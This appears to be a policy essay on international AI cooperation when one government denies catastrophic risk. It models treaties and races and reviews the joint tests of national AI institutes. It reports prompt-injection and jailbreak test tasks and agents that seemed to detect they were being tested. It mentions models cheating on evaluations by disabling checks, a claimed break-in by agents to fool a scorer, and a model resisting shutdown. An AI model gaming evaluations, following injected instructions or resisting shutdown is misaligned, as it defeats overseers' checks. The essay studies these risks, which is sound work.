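Barrett found that such agreements improve little on no cooperation when many countries share the resource. But the example is fairly encouraging about a single dissenting government. If one of the ten countries refuses on principle, four of the other nine can still make the agreement work, and it would collapse only if at least seven refused.

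Raising the stakes can leave cooperation further short of what it could achieve. If each contribution gave every state 6 instead of 3, two members would be enough to make an agreement worthwhile. A third would then prefer to stay out, since the two would carry on without it. The world would gain 100 out of a possible 500, a smaller share than before. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve most. Deterring a bigger temptation takes a bigger punishment, and punishing another country usually hurts the countries imposing the punishment.

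Game theorists object that states deal with each other for decades, and if they are patient enough, the threat of future retaliation can sustain full cooperation. Barrett replies that states can also renegotiate. After one state cheats, the others may prefer a new deal to a long punishment that also hurts them, and the cheat knows this. Two countries can often still sustain full cooperation under these conditions, but three or more may not be able to. This is one reason to expect more from a narrow bargain between Washington and Beijing than from a demanding treaty among 190 states.

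Governments can avoid the problem by promising very little. Barrett points out that every country can join a treaty and comply with it, yet all of them can still free ride by setting the obligations too low. The number of signatories is therefore poor evidence of how much they are doing. Still, he thinks that for some problems such a "broad but shallow" agreement may be better than a strict one with few members.

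The other approach is to penalise countries that stay out, for instance by restricting trade with them. The coalition then has to consider leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to countries outside an agreement. If a group of states put strict limits on training large models, developers might build their data centres elsewhere. Economists have measured leakage for greenhouse gases under the Kyoto Protocol, but estimates for frontier AI are mostly guesswork.

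Leakage makes it harder for a few countries to act alone, but it can also make their threats believable. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, members threatened to restrict trade with non-members. Members would normally have been reluctant to give up that trade, but they had a selfish reason to carry out the threat because they worried that production of the banned chemicals would move abroad. Climate change is harder because making almost anything produces emissions. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recommends breaking the problem into separate but linked agreements. Governments could do the same for AI, with one agreement on incident warnings and another on biological misuse, so that a country that rejected one could still join the other.

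Barrett thinks it is fair to sanction free riders, but that countries that do damage and have no interest in preventing it should get compensation as well as threats. This complicates the use of sanctions here, because a government that sincerely thinks AI takeover is a hoax looks more like one of those countries than a free rider, even though its developers put everyone else at risk. Nobody is going to pay the United States to be careful, but other governments could offer it something it wants, such as easier access to their markets.

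### When one country carries most of the risk

The least realistic part of the example is that the ten states are equal. A large state may value safety enough to provide it alone. If one of the ten gained 12 from its own contribution of 10, it would contribute regardless of what the others did. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for such actors, and suggest that a great power might impose safety standards for its own purposes and unintentionally benefit the rest of the world. They add that great powers acting separately could also worsen the race between them.

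Inequality does more damage when the large state refuses. Suppose that frontier AI developers in the dissenting country have a 6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, those in a second country 3 per cent and those in a third 1 per cent. These figures are only illustrative. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.94 × 0.97 × 0.99) = 9.7 per cent.

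If the second and third countries each halve their risk, the total falls to 1 − (0.94 × 0.985 × 0.995), or 7.9 per cent. If all three countries halve their risk, it falls to 4.9 per cent. The two willing countries can therefore achieve about two-fifths of that reduction by themselves. If the dissenter alone halved its risk, the total would fall to 6.9 per cent, a larger reduction than the other two achieve together. Even if the other two eliminated their own risk, they would still face the dissenter's 6 per cent.

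On these figures the coalition's effort is clearly worthwhile, but assuming that the countries' risks are independent leaves out several things that could change the answer. Developers use similar methods, so all their systems might share a hidden flaw. In the extreme case, whatever caused a catastrophe in one of the safer countries would also cause one in the dissenting country. The total risk would then stay at 6 per cent however careful the other two became.

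The coalition's actions can also change the dissenter's risk. If strict rules drove researchers and investment into the dissenting country and raised its risk from 6 to 8 per cent, the total risk would be 9.8 per cent, slightly worse than if nobody had done anything. If instead the coalition published safety methods that the dissenter's companies adopted, and the dissenter's risk fell to 4 per cent, the total would be 5.9 per cent. The coalition's effect on developers in the dissenting country could easily matter more than its own precautions.

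The calculation also treats every catastrophe as equally bad for everyone. Better disease surveillance in the coalition might stop an outbreak caused by a biological weapon from becoming a catastrophe, even though it would not make a foreign model less likely to help someone build the weapon. States can fund such defences without anyone else's consent.

### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

So far, a government that denies the danger has simply been a government that refuses. But governments join agreements for all sorts of reasons, and fear of catastrophe is only one of them. A simple condition for joining is

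*p* · *r* · *L* + *a* > *c*

where *p* is the government's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe, *r* is the share of that risk its joining would remove, *L* is the loss that a catastrophe would cause, *a* is the value of any side benefits and *c* is the cost of taking part.

Suppose that *L* is 10,000, *r* is 0.1 and *a* is 5, and that a demanding agreement, such as one that lets foreign inspectors test models before release, has a cost of 20. A government that puts the risk at 5 per cent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, expects a benefit of 55 and joins. A government that puts the risk at 0.01 per cent expects a benefit of only 5.1 and stays out. The benefit equals the cost when a government puts the risk at 1.5 per cent.

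Suppose instead that the agreement only sets up a telephone line for urgent warnings, which costs 4 and has the same side benefits. The government that puts the risk at 0.01 per cent will join, and so will one that puts it at zero, because the side benefits (*a*) exceed the cost (*c*) without counting any benefit from preventing catastrophe. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, the same month as Trump's hoax posts, looks like this kind of agreement.

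The condition also shows that believing in the risk is not enough to make joining worthwhile. A small country with no frontier developers removes hardly any of the risk by joining, however worried it is about AI. With *r* at a thousandth instead of a tenth, a 5 per cent estimate is worth only 0.5, and the country needs side benefits as much as the sceptic does. The dissenting government's participation would remove the most risk, but that government puts the lowest value on removing it.

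*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how computer chips could help verify AI agreements, sets aside cases in which people think the chance of catastrophe is low, on the grounds that serious efforts to coordinate are unlikely in those cases. This is probably right for the agreements it considers, which require large sacrifices, but too pessimistic for agreements that require little and have large side benefits.

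Lawyers have long experience of agreeing on an outcome without agreeing on the principles behind it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains that people in a legal dispute can settle on a result and fairly narrow reasons for it while leaving out their deepest principles. When they cannot agree on something abstract, they move to something more particular. Two judges might agree that an employer must give notice before firing someone, although one cares about dignity and the other about efficient labour markets.

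Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied this idea to AI policy. Some researchers worried about present harms such as biased algorithms, and others about much more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas recommended incompletely theorized agreements where a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. Both groups could support limits on military AI, for example, without settling which danger was greater. Stix and Maas pointed to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement of this method. They also cited Seth Baum, who had argued that measures against future catastrophes often have near-term benefits, so people can support them for different reasons.

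Governments are harder to bring together than researchers because they compete for power and have to defend their agreements at home. But the approach suits a dissenting government fairly well, because officials who would never sign a statement about human extinction may agree to report stolen models or warn each other about hacking by AI agents. They can truthfully tell voters that such an agreement is about crime. Leaving the word "global" out of the title might also lower *c* for an administration that objects to global governance.

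Stix and Maas acknowledged that such agreements have drawbacks. They can be brittle because the parties haven't worked out where their common ground ends. A government might join a warning line to catch foreign hackers but see no reason to report that one of its own companies' models had resisted being switched off, which could be the incident the other members most wanted to hear about. The agreements are also stopgaps, and adopting one too early can cut short a debate that might have changed people's minds. A badly drafted agreement ends up endorsing something like responsible AI development, which doesn't require anyone to act. Stix and Maas therefore wanted agreements to specify concrete actions, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

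*The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that cooperation becomes nearly impossible when one administration negotiates safety standards and the next abandons them. An agreement based on side benefits has an advantage here, because knowing about a software flaw remains useful even though a government's beliefs about catastrophe can change suddenly after an election. This may help explain why American government testing survived the change of president in 2025.

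### Restraint in a race

Side benefits can do little to motivate restraint in AI development, because a country that slows down may give up a great deal. The effect of restraint also depends on how others react. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The teams do not mind who wins if *e* is 0, while losing to a rival is as bad as a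 disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* · *e*. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

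*s* · *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* · *n*)

with a maximum of 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose full safety and the risk disappears. Under these conditions a rival that leaves the race makes the remaining teams safer, and so does anything that makes them less afraid of losing to each other.

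The result changes when everyone knows everyone's capability. The leading team can then spend some of its lead on safety, but only as much as will not tempt the runner-up to overtake it by being reckless. Call the lead Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It is indifferent when the two are equal, which gives

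*s* = Δ/*e*

for the leader, again with a maximum of 1. A team with a long lead can afford to be careful, while a team that is only just ahead takes large risks.

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as a matter of luck, not choice, but their model can also show the effect of a deliberate slowdown if we assume that slowing down lowers a country's capability. Suppose two countries have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If the trailing country slows down to 0.3, the lead doubles and the risk falls to 40 per cent. If the leader instead slows down to 0.7, its lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent. If the leader slows further, to 0.1, the other country moves ahead by 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. A slowdown therefore makes competitors more reckless when it leaves them close together.

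This result is mixed for a coalition without the United States. If the United States is ahead, restraint by its nearest rival should give American developers more room to be careful, but that rival is probably China. In this version of the model, only the runner-up affects the leader's choice, so Canada, Britain and Japan could all stop building frontier models without changing the risk.

The model's most damaging weakness here is its assumption that every team knows the risk it is running. A leader who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to give up any of its lead for safety, however long that lead is. If its rivals hold back, it wins more easily and nobody is safer. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They stress that states act on the harm they perceive rather than the actual harm. They also drop the assumption that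 a disaster is no worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which is clearly wrong if the disaster is human extinction.

Roussel and colleagues model two states choosing between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause without a treaty. If both think it less bad than losing, both race. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do so, and diplomacy and inspections could help. In another case, the leader pauses but the trailing state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues map these outcomes using the same perceived cost of catastrophe for both states, so they do not directly cover a dispute about whether the danger exists. But such a dispute would tend to undo the cooperative outcomes, because a state that would rather race anyway would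 do so even if it trusted the other to pause.

A government's confidence that it will win the AI race may affect its willingness to cooperate as much as its belief in the danger does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the study of chips and verification, assumes that winning the race is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and that the chance of catastrophe without coordination is about 10 per cent. If losing is worth nothing, a state should abandon cooperation only if its chance of winning is above about 74 per cent (1 ÷ (0.9 × 1.5)). A state that ignores the risk of catastrophe still needs a chance above about 67 per cent (1 ÷ 1.5). On these assumptions, Trump's belief that America leads "by a lot" does more to discourage cooperation than his belief that the danger is a hoax. This conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 1.5,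 and someone who expects the winner to dominate the world would choose a much larger one.

Another weakness of the 2013 model is that the teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other afterwards. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety knowledge out of self-interest when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

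Suppose that profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms race and by 10 per cent if both keep pace with safety. Two evenly matched firms are better off if both keep pace with safety once racing adds a risk of disaster of more than about 10 per cent a year. Each may still be tempted to pull ahead, but the prospect that the other could respond by racing too helps to restrain both.

Fudenberg and Koh come to nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy from Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams were safest when none of them knew anyone's capability. In the newer model, firms that can hide their progress for longer find it harder to sustain restraint, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. The assumption that firms respond to each other's progress is closer to how companies behave now, since they watch each other's releases and adjust their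 plans within weeks. Governments that want restraint should therefore probably want more openness about unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, although even very fast progress does not rule out a race. A coalition can pay for safety research without the dissenting government.

In both models, no regulator oversees the developers. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion with Stuart Armstrong about the 2013 paper, one participant suggested adding a government regulator. Another comment was that developers might need some safety just to make their products work, which would set a minimum level of safety in the race. That is plausible for ordinary reliability, since customers soon notice a model that deletes their files. They are much less likely to notice a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape, so a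 regulator would add more there. But the most important regulator would be the government of the country where the leading developers are, which is a problem if that government does not believe in the danger.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation serves the leading powers better than racing, because it lowers both the risk of catastrophe and the risk that a rival gains a decisive advantage. It concludes that international regulation is far from unrealistic if those powers come to understand the risks. A coalition that wants restraint from a dissenting government therefore has to persuade that government to take the danger seriously, or at least to doubt that it would win the race. To get cooperation on incident warnings and much of testing, the coalition only has to offer something the government already wants.

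## Joint testing by government AI institutes

Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network whose public institutes test AI models together. The United States founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is still a member, although its president now calls AI takeover a hoax. The other countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name, which omits "safety", may have helped to keep the United States in the network.

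### Launch under American leadership

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the Network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the American think tank CSIS, notes that Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement, but that in September the US government named Kenya as the last of the initial members.

CSIS also argued that leading would serve American interests. Most frontier developers are American, so the Network's decisions about testing would mainly affect American companies. The EU's AI Office was about to draw up codes of practice for those companies, and the Network would give American experts a place in discussions with that office. This argument doesn't depend on believing that AI poses a catastrophic risk, and a similar one appeared in 2026 under a very different administration.

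The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and the US AI Safety Institute became the network's first chair. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) set out four areas of work. Members would research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, develop best practices for testing it, share guidance on topics such as interpreting test results, and include countries at all levels of development. The wording commits members to little, since they "plan" to do these things, mostly "as appropriate".

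The *FACT SHEET* from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the institute, lists two other results of the launch. Members agreed that assessments of AI risk should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content such as deepfakes. The American share of $3.8 million was to come through USAID, the foreign-aid agency that the Trump administration closed the following year.

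### Why institutes test together

A joint test usually starts from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The institutes choose a risk and one or more models, then adapt and translate the benchmarks. A lead institute runs the models and uses another AI model, the judge, to mark the answers. Speakers of each language check the marks, and the institutes then compare results and try to explain the differences. Much of the test's value comes from this comparison, because two competent teams can test the same model and get different scores.

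The pilot exercise showed how easily institutes can get different results from the same test. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. One benchmark consisted of school maths problems that leading models had already mastered, yet the model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's first test and 96.4 per cent in the American one (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams shared their code and discovered that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different rules for extracting its final answer. After they fixed these differences, the model's score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2 per cent.

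On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the scores differed because the teams instructed the model differently, not because of a bug. The UK gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3, and Singapore got 77.5 with a similar approach. The American team asked the model to reason step by step, spent extra time improving its instructions and got 82.7. Both approaches are legitimate. Basic instructions show roughly what a casual user would get out of the model, and careful ones come closer to what a determined user could get. But if a government required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a test of weapons knowledge, and scores varied this much, the choice of instructions could decide whether the rule applied.

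The American institute also ran a general-knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. Members concluded that they needed native speakers to test other languages properly. An international network can provide those speakers more easily than a single institute can.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the Network published in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual part. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set, such as Cantonese with about 150 prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking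 (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Singapore ran them on two open models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, and human reviewers decided whether each answer was acceptable.

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, though no language fell more than about 10 to 15 per cent behind. They were weakest against jailbreaking prompts, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these. The testers were surprised that the models did worse on privacy in English than in the other languages.

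The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. The most common disagreement arose when the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one example, a user who had a lock of another person's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a professional. The judge passed this answer, but the human reviewer failed it for enabling the user.

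Local knowledge also affected what counted as harm. The Canadian institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, but its reviewers judged the answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so under Canadian law.

Vij and colleagues did not disclose which model earned which score, and they reported results from a single run in each language. This is acceptable in a study of testing methods, but the results would be of very little use to a regulator or a hospital choosing between the two models.

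### Agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore ran 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information on two agents, in English and eight other languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). The agents had simulated tools for actions such as sending messages or transferring money. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data or send money to a third party. In the rest, a careless agent could cause harm, for example by posting a list of tweets that included a password.

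On average, the better agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks and the weaker one 23 per cent. These pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or misusing a tool. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. Judging was also harder, and the two AI judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

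Some agents seemed to realise that the situation was artificial. One agreed to create a fake identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number, then described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. If an agent breaks rules because it thinks nothing is real, the test overstates how badly it would behave in real use. For anyone worried about loss of control, an agent that passes a test by behaving well because it suspects it is being tested is a more serious problem.

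In a separate part of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on hacking puzzles under varied conditions. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing individual tools made a significant difference. Doubling one model's text allowance barely improved its success rate, even though it had used up the original allowance on about 81 per cent of the harder puzzles it failed.

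### Who took part

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, worked out each member's role from the published reports. Their findings look like this in brief:

| Member | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Co-led, ran tests | Led languages, ran tests | Led fraud and leaks, ran tests |
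| United Kingdom | Co-led, ran tests | Led hacking, ran tests | Led hacking, ran tests |
| United States | Co-led, ran tests | Commented on hacking analysis | Absent |
| Japan | No named role | Co-led languages, ran tests | Translated and checked answers |
| Australia | No named role | Ran tests in Mandarin | Ran hacking tests |
| France | No named role | Supplied a hacking benchmark | Added tasks, ran tests |
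| South Korea | No named role | Translated and checked answers | Ran tests |
| European Union | No named role | Commented on hacking analysis | Ran hacking tests |
| Canada | No named role | Translated and checked answers | Translated and checked answers |
| Kenya | No named role | Checked Kiswahili answers | Wrote ten new tasks |

Accounts of the second exercise differ on whether the United States took part. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the other nine members but not the United States, as do Vij and colleagues. Both accounts describe the multilingual tests. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also covers the hacking tests and credits the United States with "input and analysis" on them.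 The United States therefore seems to have had a small part in the hacking tests and none in the multilingual ones.

That report came out on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office and the day before Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. The American institute had been leading tests three months earlier, but now it only commented on them. The change of government may explain its smaller role, but the exercise was probably under way before the inauguration.

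By July 2025 the United States was absent altogether. Japan's AISI says that ten countries took part, but the report itself names only nine members. The others still ran the harder hacking benchmark with code that CAISI, the American institute, had written and published, so an institute can contribute quite a lot without attending meetings.

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by October 2026. Since the summer of 2025, the members have mainly produced guidance on how to test.

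### How the word "safety" disappeared

The UK changed first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, leaving aside bias and free speech. In March, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June. NIST later removed "safety" from the name of its research consortium, but MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that the consortium still has a group on chemical and biological security.

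The Network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego that CAISI hosted. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, presented the change as part of a trend. The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed it to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not say who had proposed it. The UK also became the Network's coordinator.

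The members' documents changed more than the Network's name did. In 2024 the members wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and "minimize harm". In February 2026 they published a list of points they agreed on, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which refers instead to building trust and supporting "confident adoption". The word "safety" appears in it only as part of the Network's old name.

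The members kept their interest in sound testing and in different languages and cultures. They agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what they want to measure, publish enough for others to repeat the work, check for errors and report uncertainty. These principles are worth writing down, even though hardly anyone would dispute them, because three leading institutes have already recorded different scores on a school maths test.

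In their discussions, members and companies did not settle which measurements to prioritise, how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole AI systems as opposed to the models inside them. They also could not agree on whether an evaluation should use a risk model, meaning an explanation of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm.

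Some participants pointed out that not every test measures risk. A general-knowledge test, for example, can be useful without a theory of how AI could cause a disaster. Still, the members could not agree on whether a test should be connected to a risk, little more than a year after they had agreed in 2024 on six qualities of a good risk assessment.

The institutes met again in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three members' papers on the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details that could help people make weapons or attack computers. France advised institutes with few resources to begin by asking what decision a test would inform. None of the papers was about risk models.

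The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, its first guide for outside evaluators, at the time of the Seoul meeting. The guide covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model marks the answers. It recommends that evaluators who adjust their instructions to get the best performance from a model set aside about 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for the final test, so that they do not tune the instructions to the questions they report on. It also recommends comparing an AI judge's marks with human ones and reading transcripts of failed or strange runs.

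The guide leaves out most of the tests that bear on catastrophic risk. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how likely a model is to misbehave, or studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. Studies of this last kind are the most direct way to find out whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The guide also does not cover how to interpret results, which the members had named as a shared task in 2024. They said they might cover the missing kinds of test later, and they plan to work on agents next. Starting with the simplest tests is reasonable, but the members had already run a joint exercise on agents a year earlier.

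Some of the advice still applies to loss of control. The guide warns that models may cheat by looking up answers online or disabling checks, and recommends isolating them and cutting off internet access when a test does not need it. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how to fool an automatic scorer.

The guide also shows how quickly findings about testing go out of date. It refers evaluators to British research in which larger computing budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks. In July 2025, the members had tested weaker models and found almost no benefit from larger budgets.

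### Why the United States stays

NIST explained American membership in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026). It said CAISI takes part to encourage testing practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would continue to argue for American interests in the Network. The statement did not mention catastrophe.

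NIST does not appear to have updated this explanation since, so there is no public sign that Trump's hoax posts in September changed its position. But the clearest evidence of American activity is also from before September. UK AISI still listed the United States as a member in July, though a government can remain on the list long after its experts stop attending meetings. The members' guide builds mainly on a draft NIST guide and cites a joint paper by CAISI and UK AISI.

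The Network may have survived because its new name made it acceptable to the US government. The timing is consistent with this. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, when the name still included "safety". Five months later CAISI hosted the meeting that confirmed the new name, and the members then based their first guide mainly on American guidance.

The German Marshall Fund similarly recommends that European officials propose joint work to the Americans on cybersecurity, children's safety or catastrophic risk, and avoid calling it AI safety. This advice dates from before September 2026, and the label "catastrophic risk" is unlikely to have become more acceptable to the Americans since then.

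A less flattering explanation is that Washington stays because the Network no longer addresses catastrophic risk. The narrow scope of the Seoul guide and the disagreement over risk models support this. But the Network did little about catastrophic risk under its old name either. Its mission statement mentioned "potential global risks" without specifying them. The joint tests covered school maths, privacy, fraud and hacking puzzles, and none measured whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The members gave up an ambition more than an existing programme, since as late as February 2025 they said their work would help make tests of chemical and biological capabilities reliable.

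The administration also has no general objection to testing for catastrophic misuse, since CAISI does it at home through agreements with developers. It might well accept a joint project on biological weapons if the other members could protect the results. It would probably be less willing to join a project on loss of control, because CAISI pays little attention to that subject, which is also much closer to what Trump called a hoax.

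The United States probably remains a member because membership is useful and requires little. It lets American experts influence how other governments test American products, an advantage CSIS identified in 2024. That influence can be worth a few trips and some staff time even to a government that sees no chance of catastrophe. The renaming also made it politically easier to stay. By the same reasoning, the United States might leave if the Network began to ask for something harder to give, such as access to unreleased models.

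### What the Network cannot do

The Network cannot require developers to provide models. Its first two exercises used open models that anyone could download, and the agent tests added a closed one. None of the reports mentions an unreleased model. By contrast, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

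UK AISI also tests leading models on its own. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work. The Network's members have promised to share such results only "as appropriate". If the US government told American developers to stop working with foreign institutes, the Network could do nothing about it.

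The members also play very unequal roles. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform with its own scoring rules. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya had run a model in any of the exercises. They found no record of Canada running one either, so a lack of money does not fully explain Kenya's case. The reports do not show whether either country wanted to run one.

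This division of labour can affect the quality of the results. In the agent exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member, and Kenya had little control over the judges. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

The record is fairly encouraging for a coalition without the United States. Nine members completed the agent exercise without American staff, and six of them ran tests. Losing Singapore or the UK would damage joint testing as it has worked so far more than losing the United States would, because those two have led part of every exercise and run most of the main tests. But they would still need American developers' cooperation to test the most capable models before release.

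China is not a member of the Network. Its absence makes the members' work less complete but still useful, because each country's testing is mostly valuable whether or not others take part. Members can download and test open Chinese models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. However, they cannot use the Network to compare methods with Chinese testers or learn about unreleased Chinese models. Members are also unlikely to invite China while the United States takes part in order to counter authoritarian influence.

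### Britain and Canada

Some members are also making bilateral agreements. In October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed a partnership first announced in May 2024. According to the text published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they will work on compatible security standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges about what frontier models can do and how to test them. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Canada had already expressed worry about losing control of frontier models by signing the September declaration initiated by Finland and Norway.

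Two close allies can probably share sensitive findings more easily than ten members can, and neither has to persuade Washington that a subject is worth studying. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* in 2024 was about AI safety, but the two countries' renewed partnership is mainly about AI security. The United States was not a party to either, so American pressure cannot be the only reason governments use the word "safety" less.

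These agreements supplement the Network more than they compete with it. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the UK and Australia agreed to share information on new AI capabilities, do joint research and support the Network's work. Australia and Canada have a similar agreement.

The UK–Canada text does not give either country a right to test American models. The two governments also plan to share sensitive information through the channels of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States, so they would depend partly on the United States. This could help them if American intelligence officials take AI threats more seriously than their president does, but it would be awkward if their most sensitive report was about an American company.

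## Shared scientific assessments of AI risk

Scientists can review published research whether or not a dissenting government takes part, so scientific assessments should be among the easiest kinds of cooperation to continue without it. Their influence on a government that stayed out is harder to predict.

Ministers need assessments partly because they can find an eminent scientist to support almost any estimate of the danger. A good assessment sets out which claims most experts accept, which they dispute, and why. It normally leaves out policy recommendations so that a government can accept its description of the evidence without committing to act.

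Governments' trust in an assessment depends a good deal on who chooses the authors, who comments on drafts, whether governments have to approve the wording and what happens to a dissenting view. If governments approve the text, they will find it harder to disown later, but one unwilling government may be able to weaken it. The two main assessments of AI risk, the International AI Safety Report and the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, give governments less control than they have over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science:

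| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | A scientific bureau, mostly from governments' nominations |
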